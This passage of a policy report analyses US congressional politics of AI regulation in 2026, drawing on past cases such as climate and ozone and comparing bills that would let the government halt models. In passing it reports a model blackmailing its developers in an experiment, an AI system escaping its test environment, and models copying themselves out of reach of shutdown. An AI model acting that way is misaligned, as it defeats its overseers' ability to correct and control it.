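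Some of the legislators who oppose AI rules probably misjudge those voters, as the research would predict. By the autumn of 2026, though, it was hard to remain unaware of voters' views, because national polls kept finding majorities for regulation and at least one Republican senator had openly said how unpopular the president's stance was. The low priority voters gave AI is a better-supported explanation for most of the resistance. Until at least July, these legislators could correctly assume that opposing AI rules would lose them few votes. The same figures suggest that Democrats who made AI a campaign issue were either acting on conviction or betting that voters would come to care more.

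## How Congress handled earlier technological risks

Voters in both parties want stricter AI rules, but their agreement doesn't guarantee agreement in Congress. Republicans and Democrats passed major environmental laws together in the early 1970s and later split over climate change. Other disputed technologies never divided the parties much.

### Climate change

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress by how often their votes match its positions. In 1980 Newt Gingrich, a Georgia Republican who later became Speaker of the House, scored 50%, while Al Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, scored 35%. Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment* gives the party figures for the House.

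| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| 2000 | 77% | 17% | 60 points |
| 2019 | 95% | 13% | 82 points |

The League chooses which votes to count, and counting divisive ones widens the gap between the parties' scores. The scores also cover forests and air pollution, not just climate. But speeches about climate show a similar split. *Time to Wake Up* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2020) analysed 2,727 floor speeches and found that the parties emphasised much the same themes in 1996. By 2015 Democrats were talking more about extreme weather and public health, and Republicans more about energy production and the faults of proposed laws.

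The parties have moved apart on the environment partly because they now represent different places. In the early 1970s, energy and mining employed a slightly larger share of people in Democratic seats than in Republican ones. By 2015 the share was three times as large in Republican seats, according to Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*. However, Karol also found that senators from different parties who represented the same state had moved about as far apart as the parties had overall. Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens (2024), in *The rise of environmental polarization in Congress*, studied almost tied elections, where the voters were nearly the same whichever party won. A Republican win lowered the seat's environmental score by about 39 points in the House and 50 in the Senate.

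Party affiliation had increasingly influenced environmental votes since the late 1970s, before global warming was a prominent issue. Industry campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, which many researchers blame for the partisan split, therefore probably didn't start it, though they may have widened it. Donations are also hard to interpret. Lueck and colleagues found that when a Republican narrowly won a House seat, industries affected by environmental law became 96% more important to the member's funding, so some of the money was a response to the member's party.

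Party leaders had a clearer effect on the public. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls with an analysis of news coverage, and found that Republican voters' doubts about climate science were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. An experiment on 3,000 people supported this. Republicans seem to have reacted against the messenger, which fails the messenger test. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, but not about evolution. These findings help explain why voters divided, but not why party leaders did.

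The cost of remedies better explains the leaders' positions. Lueck and colleagues argue that early environmental laws had few obvious losers, but that later costs fell mostly on industries and rural areas already tied to the Republican Party. In June 2008 the Senate debated a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits. One of its two sponsors was a Republican, John Warner of Virginia. Gasoline cost nearly $4 a gallon at the time. Guber and colleagues describe Democrats as reluctant to raise energy bills and mostly silent while Republicans attacked the plan. The House passed a similar bill in 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against, but the Senate never held a final vote.

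Dislike of a remedy can also change what people believe about the danger. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had people read a scientific forecast of warming alongside a proposed remedy. When the remedy relied on the free market, 55% of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 22% when it relied on regulation. In another experiment, liberals similarly played down the danger of violent break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws.

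### The ozone layer

In March 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0. The treaty first froze production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and plastic foam, and then required cuts. The debate lasted two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. The vote therefore shows that the parties agreed, but it doesn't show that many senators had examined the science.

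Reagan, a Republican president who disliked regulation, supported the treaty, though not everyone in his administration agreed. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan praised the treaty for encouraging new technology and noted that chemical companies were already working on safer substitutes.

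The industry had resisted at first. A spokesman for DuPont, a leading CFC producer, said in 1986 that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation", according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*. But later that year DuPont supported international limits, which it had reason to prefer because they would also bind its foreign competitors.

NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* shows that DuPont last changed its position after the Senate vote. Early in March 1988, the company's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then announced new evidence that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had declined by 1.7% to 3%, and within three weeks of the refusal DuPont promised to stop as substitutes became available. The prospect of selling those substitutes must have made the change easier.

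Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, by 69 votes to 27, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it. Climate had long been a partisan issue by then, but American companies had replacements to sell and supported the treaty. Some Republicans who opposed most climate laws were evidently willing to limit warming when the remedy suited American industry.

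### Two vaccines

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. There was little controversy when states added the hepatitis B vaccine to the shots children need for school. In 2006 and 2007, dozens of states considered requiring the HPV vaccine, and all but one decided against it. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes the difference to how each vaccine entered politics.

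Health boards, which have little contact with party politics, normally decide which vaccines schools require, as they did for hepatitis B. Merck, the maker of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, instead paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require it. The company had also asked for fast-track federal approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and produced headlines about promiscuity. It worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. Merck also gave money to Governor Rick Perry of Texas, a Republican popular with religious conservatives, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. The Texas legislature overturned the order after the press discovered the donations.

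Merck may have been in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline had a competing vaccine on the way. Some religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose approval if the vaccine stayed voluntary. The dispute was therefore partly about parents' authority, and a parent could accept the science and still object to the mandate.

Kahan and Landrum also describe an experiment in which fictional experts with recognisable values argued about the HPV vaccine. Readers became more divided when each expert took the side that people with those values usually take, but the division disappeared when the experts switched sides. Hepatitis B is still an imperfect comparison, because it also spreads through blood and from mother to child, which made it easier to discuss without mentioning teenage sex. Kahan also explained the case with his own theory, cultural cognition. How the HPV vaccine entered politics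 probably mattered, but we can't tell how much from one pair of vaccines.

### Genetically modified food

Scientists and the public disagreed far more about genetically modified food than Republicans and Democrats did. In Pew Research Center surveys from the mid-2010s, 88% of scientists belonging to a large American association thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of adults. In 2016, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for health than other food.

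Congress acted when Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food. In March 2016 a bill to replace state rules with voluntary national labels failed in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes and the count was 48 to 49. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then negotiated a bill that still overrode state laws but made disclosure mandatory. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. Both sponsors came from farm states, and food companies preferred one national rule to many state ones. Companies could comply cheaply by printing a code for shoppers to scan.

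Large numbers of people in both parties rejected what most scientists believed, so the lack of a party divide did not mean that people were judging the risk well. If Republicans and Democrats agree about AI, both could also be wrong.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Four conditions might explain why some of these risks divided the parties and others didn't.

| | Ozone | Climate | HPV vaccine | Modified food | AI in late 2026 |
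|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm people can observe | Measured ozone loss | Gradual warming | Cancer deaths | None established | Hacking, but no catastrophe |
| Cost of the main remedy | Low, with substitutes | High | Low, but compulsory | Low | Low for testing, high for a slowdown |
| Industry | Came to support limits | Mostly opposed cap-and-trade | Maker lobbied for mandates | Wanted one national rule | Divided |
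| Prominent early voices | Scientists, then a Republican administration | Scientists, then leading Democrats | Merck and a women's group | Consumer groups and farm-state senators | Researchers and members of both parties |
| Division in Congress | None | Wide | Conflict in state legislatures | Limited | Growing, with exceptions |

Visible harm evidently isn't enough to make the parties agree, since they disagreed over HPV when it was killing about 3,000 American women a year. Nor is it necessary, since they agreed on modified food without it. Agreement matches the availability of cheap remedies more closely, particularly because both ozone depletion and HFCs had them.

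These few cases can't establish a cause. They were not a random sample, and with four conditions and four technologies, several explanations fit equally well. Congress was less polarized in 1988 than it is now, which might explain the ozone vote without any of the conditions. The Kigali vote is some evidence against that explanation, because it took place in 2022, a very partisan time.

AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make the products that cause most concern, and testing those products would cost little compared with the companies' revenue. But DuPont could replace CFCs with another chemical, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for its most capable models. A long slowdown in AI development would be closer to cap-and-trade, because it would have large costs and the groups it hurt would be organised.

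In September 2026 most of the members of Congress demanding urgent action on AI were Democrats, and a Republican president called the danger a hoax. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, louder warnings from Democrats could make Republican voters more sceptical. But unlike in the later climate debate, prominent Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis have also given warnings. The HPV experiment suggests that their warnings could keep the parties' voters from dividing further.

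### The office Congress closed

Members of Congress had to rely on other people's scientific knowledge in all of these cases. From 1972 to 1995, some of that knowledge came from Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Committee leaders requested studies, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The OTA usually set out options without recommending one.

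Critics complained that the office's studies could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress might already have decided. Conservatives also accused the office of bias, especially over Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence but thought some of its staff wanted to discredit the shield. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, replied years later that the office had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. An accurate report on a president's favourite project can look biased to his party, so the accusation doesn't settle whether the office was biased.

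After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, their leaders set out to close the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Congress held two votes that summer on plans to continue the office's work on a smaller budget. The party tallies below come from the roll calls in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) and *Legislative Branch Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1996* (1995).

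| Chamber | Republicans for keeping its work | Democrats for keeping its work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 June | 31 of 229 | 189 of 194 | Kept, 220 to 204 |
| Senate, 20 July | 10 of 54 | 35 of 45 | Rejected, 54 to 45 |

This was the House's second vote on the plan. It had lost 213 to 214 the day before, and Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were trying to vote, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close the office, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

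The closure was partisan in that most Republicans wanted it and most Democrats didn't, but it is harder to show that Republicans were punishing unwelcome science. Ron Packard, the California Republican who led the effort in the House, said the office had done a good job but duplicated the work of others. Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, both Republicans, co-sponsored the Senate plan to save it, and ten Democrats voted against that plan. Bernie Sanders, then an independent in the House, voted against keeping the office's work. The wish to cut spending probably explains much of the vote, and old complaints of bias made the office an easier target.

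The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work. It produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing".

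Company briefings fill much of the remaining gap on AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Congress lacks technical talent, "especially on the right". His organisation trains conservative staff, so he has an interest in saying this, but he has no obvious reason to make Republicans look worse than they are. If he is right, Republican offices may depend more than Democratic ones on companies and party leaders for their view of AI, even if their members reason equally well.

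The GAO has become a partisan target too. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 along party lines to cut its budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Democrats called this retribution for the GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld federal money. In May 2026 a House committee backed a smaller cut of $200 million, or about a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The dispute was about spending powers, but a cut of that size could also leave Congress with fewer people to examine AI.

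Others want to strengthen its technical staff. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make the GAO's technology team permanent. In 2025, 34 representatives led by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, asked for $6 million to revive the OTA, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves, who has studied how to rebuild it, thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. That is a tiny share of the federal budget, but Kosar points out that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to campaign for more.

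## What the evidence implies for precautionary AI policy

Congress has few technical experts of its own, and nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some members still favour precautionary policy, meaning rules that restrict a technology or require tests of it before anyone has shown that it causes serious harm. People argued about such rules long before AI, and well-informed people can support or oppose them.

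### Acting before proof

The main argument for precaution is that Congress can repeal an unnecessary rule after a few years of lost benefits, but can't undo human extinction. Proof of that danger would come too late to act on. Precaution also helps with lesser disasters, because a government needs months to hire people who can test a frontier model and can't wait for an emergency to start.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid both regulating and not regulating. Blocking a model might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a medicine that the model would have helped to find. Sunstein still accepted precaution against catastrophic harms, as long as governments also consider the downsides of the precautions.

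In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, with government dealing with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This approach works well when the harms are small enough to learn from. It would work badly for a harm that allows no second attempt, but Thierer's exception could cover such a harm, so someone who fears AI could accept his rule and still want to restrict frontier models.

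Opponents of precaution may still support some AI regulation. The policy writer Dean Ball drafted a model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, to prevent a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". It would create a three-year national "learning period" but also require transparency about frontier systems.

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that slowing down would let China write the rules and that no amount of regulation will stop AI development. In an article published by his office, he wants government to steer development instead, for example by giving faster permits to data centres that pay for their own power. His argument is strong against a long halt that only Americans observe, since the danger might still come from another country. It is much weaker against a 30-day safety test, which would shorten the American lead by at most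 30 days.

Testing has drawbacks even when it works fairly well. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which ten are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag nine dangerous models and 99 safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | 99 |
| Released | 1 | 891 |

Opponents can correctly point out that the regulator blocks 11 safe models for every dangerous one, and supporters that it stops nine of the ten dangerous ones. Which side has the better case depends on how bad the disasters would have been and how long the safe models have to wait. Delaying the 99 safe, useful models by a month for a second test is tolerable, but banning them permanently might not be.

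Politicians can oppose precaution without being irrational, so a better test of their reasoning is whether they apply the same standard to every risk. Someone who demands proof of an AI catastrophe but would act at once on an unproven forecast that China will win the AI race is being precautionary about only one of the two dangers. So is someone who would halt AI over a small chance of extinction but won't consider the chance that a halt would leave an authoritarian state in control of the technology.

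### Who has to prove what

By early December 2026, members of Congress had produced at least eight proposals that would let the government stop a model.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Leading members |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Until it meets federal safety criteria | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| "Kill switch" bill (July 2026) | When the government considers it too risky | Moran (R), Lieu (D) |
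| FRONTIER Act, original (July 2026) | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R), Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) |
| Senate talks (September 2026) | When the government judges it unsafe, subject to a court challenge | Thune, Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Always, if it is superintelligent | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |
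| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | When it is dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | Trahan (D) |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (December 2026) | When it seems unacceptably dangerous | Maloy (R), Jacobs, Beyer (D) |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Until the government approves it | Schiff (D) |

Under the original FRONTIER Act, the government must justify suspending a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but has to defend the order if the developer asks for a hearing. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. Independent assessors would also check whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to what Sunstein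 recommends.

Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would put the burden on the developer, who could not deploy an advanced system until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. Both proposals are more precautionary than the FRONTIER Act, and Sunstein's objection applies more strongly to them because a slow or timid regulator could hold up a safe model by failing to decide.

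The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* partly addresses that objection. One of its purposes is to give Congress test results on which to base later rules, so the restriction would also produce the evidence that is now missing. A year of testing could support either relaxing the rules or tightening them.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would give the government power to shut down or restrict a model. That power is useful only while someone can still carry out the order. If a model has copied itself, or thieves have taken it, shutting down the developer's computers won't stop the copy. A kill switch therefore works best alongside testing that finds the danger earlier.

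A bill's criteria for covering models matter as much as the power to stop them. The original FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Annual audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending. Continuing outside assessment applies only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. These thresholds address the worry that regulation would crush small companies, but a rich laboratory with no revenue could train a very capable model and avoid the audits.

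The Commerce Department could also raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a model below the thresholds in 2029 might be more dangerous than one above them in 2026. Someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe would want the department to be able to lower the thresholds too.

The SAFE AI Act draft is stricter. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, could also require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, where AI systems develop their successors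 without people.

Sanders and Casar would go furthest. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) notes that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI. The draft SAFE AI Act, which one Republican already supports, could achieve much the same result through CAISI.

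Even Democrats who may run for president have avoided endorsing a halt. Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that only one answered directly, none embraced the idea and almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, asked about a pause, "but then what?" His question matters because a pause reduces the risk only if people use the time to make the next models safer.

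### State laws and deadlines

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Its targets include laws in California and Illinois as well as New York's RAISE Act. States could still protect children and regulate the people who use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act all let states keep stronger laws.

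There is a serious case both for a single federal regulator and for state laws. One set of audits costs less than several, and a federal auditor may be better than anything a small state can afford. But state laws protect against a weak federal regulator. California has just enacted laws on independent assessment of frontier models and on a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). If Congress replaced such laws with a federal office and a later president left it unstaffed, nobody would be checking frontier models.

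The bills also set different deadlines. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing and set fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The original FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main regulations. The SAFE AI Act draft would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress enacted it in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

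AI can change a lot in that time. In June 2025 members of Congress were discussing an experiment in which a model had blackmailed its developers, and thirteen months later AI agents broke into a real company. But an agency that has to write safety standards in 90 days will probably copy them from the companies it regulates, so it makes sense to introduce the emergency power first and the standards later.

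### The votes in January 2027

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have 56 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, and Republicans will have 44 and about 180.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 255 | 0 | 0% |
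| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 255 | 35 | 19% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

These figures assume that everyone votes and every Democrat votes yes. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. A bill the president signs needs seven fewer Republican senators and about 35 fewer House Republicans than one that has to override a veto. Trump opposes mandatory rules, but the White House has considered turning its voluntary accord with AI companies into regulation, so a veto is likely but not certain.

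Five House Republicans have backed bills or drafts that would let the government stop a model. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, Nathaniel Moran the kill switch bill, and Celeste Maloy the SAFE AI Act draft. Even if all five return in January and agree on one bill, overriding a veto would take about 30 more Republicans. In the Senate, Hawley leads a bill, and John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating one. If all three backed the same text, it would need one more Republican to reach 60 votes.

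They don't yet back the same text, and state law is a large part of the reason. The original FRONTIER Act overrode state laws and had three sponsors from each party. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking. That suggests his support depended on overriding state law. But the bill changed in other ways too, and Democrats had won the House in the meantime, which gave Trahan less reason to compromise.

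A clause overriding state laws could also lose votes. If it won eight Republican senators but lost five Democrats, a bill that started with 56 votes would have 59, one short of the 60 it needs. The clause would not win every Republican, because Maloy said she wanted room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A narrower override, covering only paperwork that duplicates federal reports, might lose fewer votes in both parties.

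Surprisingly, some Republicans have backed giving the government power to stop a model. Every bill that the five House Republicans sponsored includes this power, as do Hawley's bill and the Senate negotiators' plans. In the states, by contrast, agreement between the parties usually weakened as bills became more demanding. The five sponsors may be unusual Republicans, but their example suggests that a federal bill can be strict about a few dangerous models and still get some Republican support.

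### Acting after a crisis

Alarming events have already brought some members together, and members who respond to real incidents are following the evidence test. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. According to LawAI (2026), Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability persuaded her to join him. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Houchin cited the OpenAI system that had broken out of its testing environment that week, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

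But alarm fades quickly. LaCasse reports that the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, largely motivated the Senate talks in September. People close to those talks hoped to introduce a bill within about a week and thought it was the only realistic chance before the election. Congress did not pass one before the election.

Waiting for a crisis also gives up the main advantage of precaution, which is preventing irreversible harm. Congress can learn from a small disaster, but the first disaster may be irreversible. A frightened Congress may also write a law aimed at the last incident, for instance by focusing on hacking when the next danger is biological.

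Both problems are smaller if members prepare before the next incident. Bills that have gone through hearings will be better than bills written in a week. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu want a House select committee on AI with subpoena power, which could keep collecting evidence after reporters stop covering an incident. LaCasse notes that Democrats on existing committees may resist a select committee because they would lose some of their authority over AI.

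### Starting with transparency

Rules that require only disclosure should attract the widest support. They cost little, take no product off the market, and help people who disagree about the danger find out who is right. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, for example, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

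A weak law could take the place of a strong one, because once Congress has passed something called an AI safety act, members can tell voters the problem is solved. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and feared that it could prevent better regulation later. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

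Other groups have refused in advance to accept disclosure alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included the liberal group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand because it has no binding federal standards. The original also fails to meet the third, on state freedom. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest, so at least one strong bill could win support from both a coalition this broad and a Republican member.

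Disclosure laws don't always displace stronger rules. Illinois first required notice and consent for AI in hiring, then added reporting two years later. Hawley and Blumenthal include a second step in their bill, which would require a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The options for that recommendation include licensing and a new agency. A transparency law is much less likely to block later rules if it has a deadline like this and leaves state laws in place.

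Even modest duties meet resistance. A safety group found the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while industry critics objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Low-cost rules can therefore become stricter during negotiation without losing their Republican sponsors, at least when the sponsors helped to write them.

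### AI as a matter of national security

Republicans and Democrats cooperate readily when the threat is foreign. On 23 July 2026, Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill with one House member from each party to help companies share information about attacks. The bill deals partly with distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a stronger model's answers, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Just over four months later, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act without a Republican. The first bill helps AI companies while the second restrains them, so the national security framing can't explain all of the difference in support.

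Stan reports that Cruz described the Senate talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. This framing may leave out loss of control, which does not involve a foreign enemy and may not involve a weapon. A law written against adversaries might not cover an American company's own model. Talk of rivals also strengthens the argument for racing China. A member who accepts testing because China might steal a model could also oppose a slowdown out of concern about China.

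Justifying AI policy on security grounds also encourages secrecy. In August the White House shared its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models with a handful of companies but did not publish the details, and LaCasse reports that a nonprofit sued to obtain them. Some test results need to stay secret because they could help an attacker, but voters and most members of Congress can't judge whether a test is adequate if they don't know what it measures. A law could keep the results confidential and still require the government to publish its standards and the number of models it has blocked.

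### Messengers from one's own party

People listen more to their own side, so supporters of a bill often look for a sponsor from each party. When Jacobs and Maloy released their outline, Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that no industry gets to police itself. Maloy spoke of clear rules and of companies showing "they've done their homework". Moran has also tried to persuade Republicans, arguing that to win in 2028 they should offer safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan told Democrats not to wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails.

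The evidence for this approach is good, though it comes from studies of the public rather than politicians. In the HPV vaccine experiment, readers stopped dividing along cultural lines when the experts took unexpected sides. Party cues had less effect on support for an energy law when some members of both parties backed it. A good bill can also lose support because of who promotes it. Some Republicans may reject the MONITOR Act without reading it because Schiff led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial.

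The objection to tailoring the message to the party is that it exploits bias instead of correcting it. If a Republican supports testing only because Maloy does, he has failed the messenger test, even if testing is a good idea. If the method were widely used, it could also teach members to check for the right name on a bill before considering its contents.

That objection applies to some messages but not others. Jacobs and Maloy emphasised different reasons, but both described the same provisions, and their statements appeared in the same press release, where anyone could compare them. It would be manipulative to tell Republicans that a bill protects companies and Democrats that it punishes them. Sponsors can check their messages by asking whether they would be content for each party to read what they told the other.

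A trusted messenger may also be less necessary. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that arguments persuaded partisans about equally well when their leader disagreed, so the best use of a Republican sponsor is to get colleagues to read the evidence. Support that depends on the sponsor alone could disappear after one hostile post from the president, whereas a member who has studied what happened at Hugging Face would still have a reason to vote for the bill.
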